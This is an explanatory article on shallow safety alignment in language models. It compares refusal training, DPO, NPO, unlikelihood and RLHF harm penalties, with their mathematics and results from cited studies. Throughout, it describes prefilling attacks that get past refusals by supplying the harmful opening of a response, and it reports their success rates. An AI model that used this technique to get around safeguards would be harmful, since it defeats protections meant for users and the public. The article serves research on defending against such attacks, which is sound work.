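# Penalising Harmful Outputs or Training Refusals: Which Better Fixes Shallow Safety Alignment?

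## What is shallow alignment, and how do refusal training and output penalties differ?

Shallow safety alignment is a weakness of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and the models mostly do when the request is plain. But the training has often changed little more than the first few words of the answer. If something gets the model past those words, such as a user typing the start of the answer for it, the model may go on to write what it would normally refuse to write. Developers could respond by strengthening refusals, with more training or better methods, or by penalising harmful answers themselves.

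### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything in the response so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the response, and the next step begins. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The probability of the whole response is then a product of single steps:

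$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

Each factor depends on the tokens already in place, and the calculation is the same whoever wrote them. Someone can therefore write the start of a response and have the model continue it, which is called prefilling. Prefilling has innocent uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of developer documentation, recommended it for skipping preambles and getting output in a fixed format. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can prefill its responses freely.

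Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any document, including harmful ones. Developers then apply safety training, which usually combines two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example answers and raises the probability of those answers. For a harmful prompt the example answer is a refusal $r$, and training minimises

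$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability. This is refusal training in its simplest form.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers. A second model, which has learned from people's preferences between answers, gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward alone can drag a model a long way from sensible text, so developers add a leash. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) describes the arrangement as maximising reward while staying close to the model as it was before alignment, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual way to write it is

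$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the leash.

$D_{\text{KL}}$ stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

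$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

with the sum running over all tokens $v$. It is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows as $P$ puts weight on tokens to which $Q$ gives little. Suppose a base model opens its answer to some harmful prompt with a refusing word 10% of the time, and the safety-trained version does so 99% of the time. Lumping all other words together, the divergence at that position is about 2.2, using natural logarithms. If at the thirtieth token both versions give the same probabilities, the divergence there is zero: safety training has left that prediction alone.

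Researchers measure a model's safety by sending it a list of harmful requests and counting the harmful responses. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack gets a response that the judge scores as harmful. This rate depends on the requests, the attack and the judge, so figures from different papers are rarely exactly comparable.

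### The diagnosis

Researchers already suspected that safety training stops at the first few tokens when *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and measured it. The paper studied two open models of about seven billion parameters, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each of which has a base version and a safety-trained chat version. Its test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, and GPT-4 judged the responses.

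They began with the way refusals start. The chat version of Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. That could be a mere habit of style. But when the researchers prefilled openings of this kind on the base models, which had no safety training at all, the share of harmful responses collapsed:

| Opening given to the base model | Llama-2-7B: harmful responses | Gemma-7B: harmful responses |
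|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary writing, people who begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what was asked, and a base model learns this pattern from its training text. Safety training could therefore get most of its apparent benefit just by making a refusing opening likely, without changing how the model continues from there.

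Does real safety training take the shortcut? To find out, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model token by token. They needed harmful answers to the 330 instructions, and got them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position $k$ of each harmful answer $y$ they computed

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

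In both model families, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on.

To test the model's behaviour, the researchers prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful response and let it continue. Without prefilled tokens, its rate of harmful responses was near zero. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. The first five tokens therefore account for most of the increase, and the next thirty-five add only about fifteen points. Even with forty, the judge did not count about 43% of responses as harmful, which may mean that a fair amount of safety training survives past the opening. Some of those responses could equally be harmless because the model answered poorly, since even the Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses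 to only 68.6% of the instructions without prefilled tokens.

How can a model be safe in ordinary use and this easy to tip over? Take a harmful answer $h$ and split off its first token:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

In an extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training drives the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one. The product is zero, so the model never gives the harmful answer on its own, but it always completes the answer if someone supplies $h_1$.

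They attribute shallow alignment to the examples used in training. People who write example answers for SFT do not naturally write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In RLHF, the reward applies to what the model itself writes. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow. This is a reason for caution about using output penalties to fix shallow alignment, because Llama-2-Chat was still shallowly aligned after RLHF, which scores whole outputs.

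Attackers who cannot write into the response can exploit the weakness too. Some alter the prompt to make an agreeable opening more likely, which succeeded on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI instructions against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Others sample answers at unusual settings until one starts without a refusal, which succeeded on 54.9%. Qi and colleagues also linked the same early tokens to how easily further fine-tuning undoes safety, and tried a remedy that trained the model to return to a refusal after a harmful start. In the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, they add that shallowness does not explain every vulnerability.

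### Newer models

Later researchers have mostly treated the diagnosis as settled and built on it, although Llama-2 and the first Gemma are old models and seven billion parameters is small. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition with two conditions. Before some position $t_1$, the safety-trained model's next-token distribution closely matches the safety data, and after some position $t_2$, it closely matches the base model's. If a response contains a harmful prefix longer than $t_2$, we should therefore expect the model to continue roughly as the base model would.

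Lyu and colleagues also derive a reason why the training signal fades at later tokens, and they doubt that depth alone explains the problem. In their experiments, a model could start producing harmful text in the middle of a refusal, after many refusing tokens. On that view, training the model to give longer or firmer refusals is not enough, because it must be able to stop producing harmful text wherever it starts.

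Prefilling still works on most models that people have tried. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), agreeable openings of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five models, including Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The training that the paper proposes reduced that rate to 21.7%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that longer harmful prefixes succeeded more often, as Qi and colleagues had. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that prefilling works on all the major recent families of models with downloadable weights, though some reasoning models, which write out their deliberation before they answer, held up better.

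Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer harmful prefixes, from dozens to thousands of tokens. Twenty-five tokens cut refusals on one standard set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but after 100 tokens it was less than a quarter. The researchers measured refusals by searching the next fifty tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". A vague or off-topic response would therefore count as a failure to refuse, even though a judge that looks for harmful content might pass it, so a refusal rate of 10% does not mean an attack success rate of 90%.

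Closed models are harder to assess. Anthropic still tests for the weakness, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists susceptibility to prefilling among a few points on which the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Outside developers can no longer prefill Claude 4.6 and later versions in the ordinary way, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno.

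The prefill test is also becoming harder to interpret. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues published by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models notice that someone else has written part of their response. When prompted to check, Claude Opus 4.5 detected prefilled text that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the inserted text. A recent model that resists a harmful prefix may therefore be reacting to text that seems unlike its own, so the test may reveal little about what the model would do after writing a harmful opening itself.

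Safety alignment need not be shallow, at least by the KL measure. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, repeats the token-by-token comparison with the base model. It finds that divergence stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and is very low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent and write down a decision, such as to comply or to refuse, before replying. The effect of this training was concentrated in that brief deliberation. They consider this an advantage, because if a short span at the start steers everything after it, it is a good place to put an explicit decision. High divergence at late tokens shows only that the predictions there have changed, so a test of behaviour is still needed to learn whether they have become safer.

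### What "input versus output" runs together

Refusal training is training on outputs, just as penalising harmful answers is, even though it teaches the model to react to harmful prompts. Every term in the SFT loss above is the log-probability of a response token given the prompt $x$, and no term scores the model on the prompt's own tokens. The prompt determines the target response, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and an ordinary answer if it is not.

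Safety training methods differ mainly in three choices, which a developer can make largely independently: whether the training promotes refusals or suppresses harmful outputs, which partial responses it covers, and whether it acts on text or on the model's internal states.

Take promoting and suppressing. SFT on refusals only promotes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that learns from pairs of answers, does both. Given a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$ to the same prompt, its loss for that pair is

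$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely than it was under the base model, or when the harmful answer becomes less likely. If an output penalty is any training term that lowers the probability or reward of a harmful response, then DPO on such pairs already includes one. So does RLHF when harmful answers earn a lower reward.

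At a single position in a response, refusal training and output penalties are less different than they sound. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of a refusal's first word lowers the probability of every other first word, including "Sure". But refusal training specifies which response should become more likely, while an output penalty only makes one answer less likely. That answer could be replaced by a refusal, nonsense, or the same harmful content in other words.

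The choice of partial responses matters because the model predicts each token from the partial response before it, and training acts directly only on the predictions it includes. Other predictions change only as a side effect, through shared parameters. SFT on refusals trains the model's predictions after the prompt alone, then after "I", then after "I cannot", and so on to the end of the refusal, but never partway through a harmful answer. DPO does use harmful answers, but as fixed examples, and it scores each one as a whole. RLHF is on-policy, so it uses responses the model generates during training, and fewer of these have harmful openings as the model learns to refuse.

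Qi and colleagues' explanation of shallowness is mainly about how far into a response training reaches, and has little to do with whether it promotes refusals or suppresses harmful answers. A developer can promote refusals deep inside a response by starting from a harmful prefix and rewarding the return to safety (recovery training), while a penalty on harmful answers can have almost no effect beyond the first few tokens.

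All of this training acts on text, because the loss or the reward depends on which tokens the model produces. But between the prompt and the next token, the model computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Training can target these internal states directly, for instance by penalising the states that accompany harmful content. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's text and its internal states don't always match. They inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through harmful and harmless responses, and recorded the internal states at that marker. A simple linear classifier could use these states to tell the two kinds of response apart with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The same kind of classifier did much worse on the states at the last token the model had written.

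So a model's internal states can contain a clear signal of harm even as it continues to write harmful text. This is some reason to think that training on internal states could fix what training on text misses, though the model won't necessarily act on a signal just because a classifier can read it.

The main kinds of training sort as follows:

| Training | Promotes or suppresses | Partial responses it visits | Acts on |
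|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals | promotes a refusal | refusals, from fixed examples | text |
| DPO on pairs of answers | both | refusals and harmful answers, from fixed examples | text |
| RLHF with a lower reward for harm | both, through the reward | the model's own responses | text |
| Recovery training | promotes a refusal | harmful prefixes and the refusals that follow them | text |
| Penalty on internal states | suppresses harm | varies with the method | internal states |

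Most experiments that compare two rows change more than one column, so a better score does not show which change caused it.

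## How can training penalise a harmful output?

The simplest penalty takes the loss that teaches a model an answer and reverses its sign. Supervised fine-tuning on a harmful answer $h$ would minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(h \mid x)$. The penalty minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x)$$

Training can penalise a harmful output through gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to increase the loss on that output instead of reducing it. The developer supplies the harmful answers as fixed examples. The method is common in research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove a model's ability to produce certain content.

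One position in a response is enough to see how this penalty works and how others differ from it. At each position the model computes a score for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, the logit $z_v$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the next token of the harmful answer has probability $p$. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$, so gradient ascent lowers the logit by $1-p$ times the step size. This factor is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, so the reduction is largest for tokens that the model has almost stopped producing.

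Unlikelihood training does the reverse. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed minimising

$$L_{\text{UL}}(\theta) = -\log(1-p)$$

for each unwanted token. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $1-p$ leaves a force of $p$. That is 0.99 when the unwanted token is nearly certain and 0.01 when it is rare, so the push dies away once it has done its work.

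Welleck and colleagues built two versions of this loss to stop models repeating themselves. One penalises tokens at each position of a fixed training text. The other has the model write a continuation and penalises the tokens in it that belong to repeated phrases. Harm is harder to locate than repetition, because harmful answers consist mostly of ordinary words. A developer could avoid choosing tokens by using the probability of the whole answer as $p$, but that number is tiny. If each of 100 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability of about 0.00003, and the push on every token shrinks by roughly that factor.

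### Why gradient ascent can wreck a model

The gradient ascent loss has no lower limit. As $p$ falls towards zero, $\log p$ falls towards minus infinity and the force rises towards 1, so training keeps pushing down a token the model already almost never produces.

As gradient ascent lowers the harmful token's probability, it raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so tokens that were already likely gain most. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose the harmful token is down to 1%, and two harmless tokens have 60% and 39%. Five more steps of size 1 take the first harmless token to 94% and the second to 6%, although the harmful token had almost no probability left to lose. Five steps of unlikelihood training from the same start would change almost nothing.

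In a real model the damage also spreads between contexts, because training changes parameters that all predictions share. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a standard unlearning test, in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

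Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before this training. Write $\rho_h = \pi_\theta(h \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)$ for the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \rho_h^{\beta}\right)$$

which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent one multiplied by a weight:

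$$W = \frac{2\rho_h^{\beta}}{1+\rho_h^{\beta}}$$

At the start $\rho_h = 1$ and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight is about 0.48 when the harmful answer has a tenth of its original probability, 0.18 at a hundredth and 0.02 at a ten-thousandth. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

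The push never stops altogether. In a simplified model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. In tests on the invented authors, forgetting under NPO levelled off after several passes through the data. The researchers got the best results by also training on text that the model should remember, which improved both forgetting and general usefulness, up to a point.

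NPO computes its weight from the probability of the whole answer. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 5% less likely, $\rho_h$ falls to about 0.006, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the weight falls to 0.14. The weight and the loss are the same if the first token alone falls to 0.6% of its earlier probability and the other 99 do not change, which is the most extreme form of shallow alignment.

NPO also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that NPO updates consistently moved the model towards the answers it gave after training. This suggests that the penalty has a fairly stable target, even though nobody chose it. For safety training, a developer would want to choose the target, and methods built on NPO usually add a loss that promotes refusals.

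### What DPO does with a refusal and a harmful answer

DPO includes the replacement from the start, as the preferred answer in each pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the original recipe, in which the reference model writes both answers and people choose between them. The pairs then stay fixed, even if the model being trained stops writing anything like them.

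With $\rho_r$ for the refusal's probability relative to the reference model, a DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\rho_h^{\beta}}{\rho_r^{\beta}+\rho_h^{\beta}} \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely by gradient ascent on its loss. The fraction in front is a weight that starts at one half and falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's output could degenerate.

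The weight that protects the model can also weaken training too soon, according to Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. They analysed DPO as if the model chose its whole response in one step, with a single logit for each possible response. In this setting, DPO raises the refusal's logit and lowers the harmful answer's by equal amounts, and leaves the others alone. Both changes shrink once the gap between the two logits is large, even if the refusal is still unlikely.

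Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.1%, gives the harmful answer in the training data with probability 50%, and gives a reworded version of that answer with probability 49.9%. If DPO raises the refusal's logit by 5 and lowers the first harmful answer's by 5, the probabilities become 23% for the refusal, 0.5% for that harmful answer, and 77% for the reworded one. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO's weight on this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so training on it has nearly stopped while the model still usually gives a harmful answer. The gradient raising the refusal's logit is now about 0.003 under DPO, whereas it would be 0.77 under plain refusal training.

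Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPO suppresses harmful answers at the expense of reinforcing refusals. Their own formula gives the two pushes equal weight at every step, so the imbalance lies in when training stops. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a related point: the loss can reach its minimum by driving the dispreferred answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is to separate the two jobs:

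$$L_{\text{DOOR}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) + \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho_h^{\beta}\right)$$

The first term trains the model to recover from harmful prefixes of random length, and its gradient no longer depends on how far the probability of the harmful answer has fallen. The second term is negative preference optimisation (NPO).

Treating a response as a single choice simplifies the algebra, but a real model generates a response one token at a time. The gap between the refusal and the harmful answer is a sum over all their tokens, and the same weight scales the gradient at every token. A large change at the first few tokens can therefore shrink the weight for the rest of the response. The analysis also gives each response its own logit, whereas in a real model all responses share parameters.

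DPO goes further before it fades when $\beta$ is small. At a gap of 10 in log-probability, the weight is 0.007 with $\beta = 0.5$ but 0.38 with $\beta = 0.05$. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a large and a small $\beta$ on the same 100 harmful requests. Before this training, the model gave each token of the harmful answers a probability of about 56% (geometric mean). That fell to 37% with the large $\beta$ and to less than one in a million with the small one. They count the small-$\beta$ version as a form of unlearning, so "DPO" in a table of results can mean a mild preference or near-total suppression. Too small a $\beta$ can also damage the model. In experiments reported in *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), the quality of Llama-3.1's answers collapsed at $\beta = 0.01$.

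### Likelihood displacement

If every response had its own logit, DPO would always make the refusal more likely. In practice, the preferred response often becomes less likely during training, along with the dispreferred one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and show that it can cause a model trained to refuse harmful requests to refuse them less often.

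Their smallest experiments used one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". In these runs the probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84, from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This happens because of how the model computes logits. It compares its internal state with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Training on this pair moves the internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which cancels much of what the two words have in common. What remains may point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

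The same happened with refusals. For each unsafe prompt, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers, marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal, and settled ties with a reward model. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and a small Gemma model's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

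This is weaker evidence against penalising outputs than it looks, because in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the penalty usually fell on a refusal. When Razin and colleagues used a different set of pairs, with answers from a range of models and labels from people, the preferred answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs whose two answers were least alike, judged by the model's internal states, also prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answer worked too, though refusals rose less. These results suggest pairing a refusal with a clearly harmful answer.

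Later work has found displacement in ordinary safety training too, with less alarming results. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained several families of open models on a public safety dataset. DPO and a safety-specific variant both made the preferred answers much less likely, as the paper shows for Gemma-2. Yet both were among the best methods at preventing harmful responses, so the lost probability evidently did not go mainly to harmful text. Both also increased over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and made answers poorer. Cherednichenko and Klypa's own loss also pulls the model towards the reference model on both answers in each pair, which kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

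Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to DPO's KL penalty. The penalty is supposed to keep the model close to the reference over all possible responses, but DPO's loss contains only the two in each pair. They prove that the same loss also corresponds to an optimisation problem in which the penalty covers only those two responses. Under mild conditions, every solution to that problem cuts each response's probability to at most $1/e$, about 37%, of its original value. They changed the divergence to remove this tendency and found less displacement on a summarisation task, but they did not test refusals.

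Other fixes change the training on only one answer in the pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the penalty on a dispreferred answer once it is unlikely, much as NPO does. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a supervised loss on the preferred answer, and that answer's probability fell little, but the study did not check whether it would have fallen further without the loss.

### Scoring the model's own answers

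All the losses on whole answers so far use examples that somebody prepared. Reinforcement learning instead penalises whichever of the model's own responses a judge scores as harmful. Stripped of any reward for helpfulness, the objective in Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, is to minimise

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\text{Harm}(y)\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

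where $\text{Harm}(y)$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can add a reward for helpfulness, or do as Safe-RLHF does and train a separate model to score harm, which then serves as a constraint on the main one.

If one token at a single position is harmful and all others are harmless, expected harm is that token's probability, $p$. Its derivative with respect to the harmful token's logit is $p(1-p)$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the force is greatest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The table compares this penalty with the others that need no preferred answer. The NPO column assumes $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference probability of 0.99.

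| Probability of the harmful token | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Penalising expected harm has two advantages over penalising fixed answers. First, the KL term gives training a definite stopping point. In the ideal solution, every fully harmful response has its base probability multiplied by $e^{-\lambda}$, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. If the base model would produce harm 90% of the time and $\lambda = 5$, the trained model does so about 6% of the time. Second, the penalty covers any response the judge recognises as harmful. In the earlier example, DPO left the reworded answer at 77% because it wasn't in the training data. Training on expected harm would penalise that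 answer each time the model produced it.

Reinforcement learning can penalise only the responses that the model writes during training. A model that gives a harmful response once in a thousand attempts has about a 6% chance of producing even one in a batch of 64. Training is just as hard when nearly every response is harmful, because there are few better responses to reinforce. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They showed that the expected gradient for any prompt approaches zero as the spread of rewards among the model's responses does, even if the average reward is low. Supervised training avoids this problem because its examples can be responses that the model would not write.

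Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that a little supervised training before reinforcement learning helps. On some tasks, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Safety training commonly follows this order. The examples of refusals move the model away from the extreme at which everything it writes is harmful, but if they work well, they move it most of the way to the opposite extreme, at which nothing it writes is harmful.

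## Why can a penalty on whole outputs leave later tokens unchanged?

Suppose that a response has only two steps. The model writes a harmful opening with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses. After a harmful opening, it writes a harmful continuation with probability $q$ and otherwise backs out. A judge reads the finished response and counts it as harmful only if the opening and the continuation both were. Expected harm is then $pq$. If each probability has its own logit, $z_p$ and $z_q$, the gradients are

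$$\frac{\partial (pq)}{\partial z_p} = q\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial (pq)}{\partial z_q} = p\,q(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.95$, the gradient is 0.228 for the opening and 0.0285 for the continuation, so it is eight times as large for the opening. Once training has reduced $p$ to 0.001, the gradient for the continuation is 0.0000475, 600 times smaller than at the start. Expected harm is now below 0.1%, so a safety test with ordinary prompts would find almost no harmful outputs. But if an attacker prefills the opening, the probability of a harmful continuation is still $q = 0.95$.

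$q$ also falls a little as $p$ falls. If both logits follow their gradients in small steps, $\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{1-q}$ changes by the same amount as the same expression with $p$ in place of $q$, so $q$ is still about 0.915 when $p$ reaches 0.001.

Two factors reduce the continuation's gradient. The first is $p$, because training reaches the continuation only after the model writes a harmful opening. The second is $1-q$, which is small because the model is already almost sure how to continue. Young extends the calculation to responses of any length. Lyu and colleagues study training on fixed examples, where the model's chance of writing the opening doesn't matter, so their argument depends only on the model's confidence.

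### How a score on the whole response reaches each token

Young analyses an objective that combines expected harm with a KL penalty. The harm score depends on the complete response, so the last sentence can count for as much as the first. Young's argument therefore still applies to a developer who switches from rewarding refusals to penalising whole harmful outputs.

The derivation follows expected harm as the response grows. Define

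$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

which is the average harm score of all the ways the model might finish the response after its first $t$ tokens. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the expected harm for the prompt. After the last one, $h_T$ is the actual score. In the two-step example $h_0$ is 0.57, a harmful opening raises it to 0.95, and a refusal lowers it to 0.

Averaged over the possible next tokens, expected harm stays where it was: $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.57$. A sequence with this property is a martingale. Each token brings a surprise $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, whose average is zero given the tokens before it, and the final score is the starting value plus all the surprises:

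$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t$$

The next ingredient is a standard identity for the gradient of an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Now replace $\text{Harm}(y)$ with the sum of surprises and multiply out. Each product pairs the surprise at some position $s$ with the log-probability gradient at some position $t$. If $s$ comes before $t$, the surprise is already known when the model picks token $t$, and the log-probability gradient averages to zero over that pick. If $s$ comes after $t$, the surprise averages to zero whichever token the model picked. The constant $h_0$ drops out too, so only the products with $s = t$ survive:

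$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Harm}(y)\right] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\text{Cov}\left(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, so a position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there changes expected harm. In the example, the covariance at the continuation is 0.0475, and the model gets there 60% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of 0.0285.

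Suppose the harm score depends only on the first $k$ tokens. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. After position $k$, expected harm is the same whichever token the model picks. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so the gradient from these later positions is exactly zero, and more data or a better optimiser would not change that.

A softer version covers cases in which early tokens mostly settle the score. The harm information at position $t$ is the average variance of $h_t$ given the tokens before it:

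$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(h_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

The sum of $I_t$ over all positions equals the total variance of the harm score. In the example, the opening accounts for 0.2166 of a total of 0.2451, or 88%. Young proves that the gradient from a position is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I_t}$. The gradient can be much smaller than this limit. When $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.001, $\sqrt{I_t}$ for the continuation shrinks by a factor of about 24, while the gradient shrinks by a factor of 600.

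In their 2023 work on vanishing gradients, Razin and colleagues tried to make up for weak gradients with a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output, but none was adequate. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient for the whole batch rather than for each prompt, so a prompt with little spread in its rewards still contributes almost nothing to the update compared with the others. The experiments used GPT-2 and T5, two small older models, on text-generation tasks unrelated to safety.

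### Do the first few tokens settle the score?

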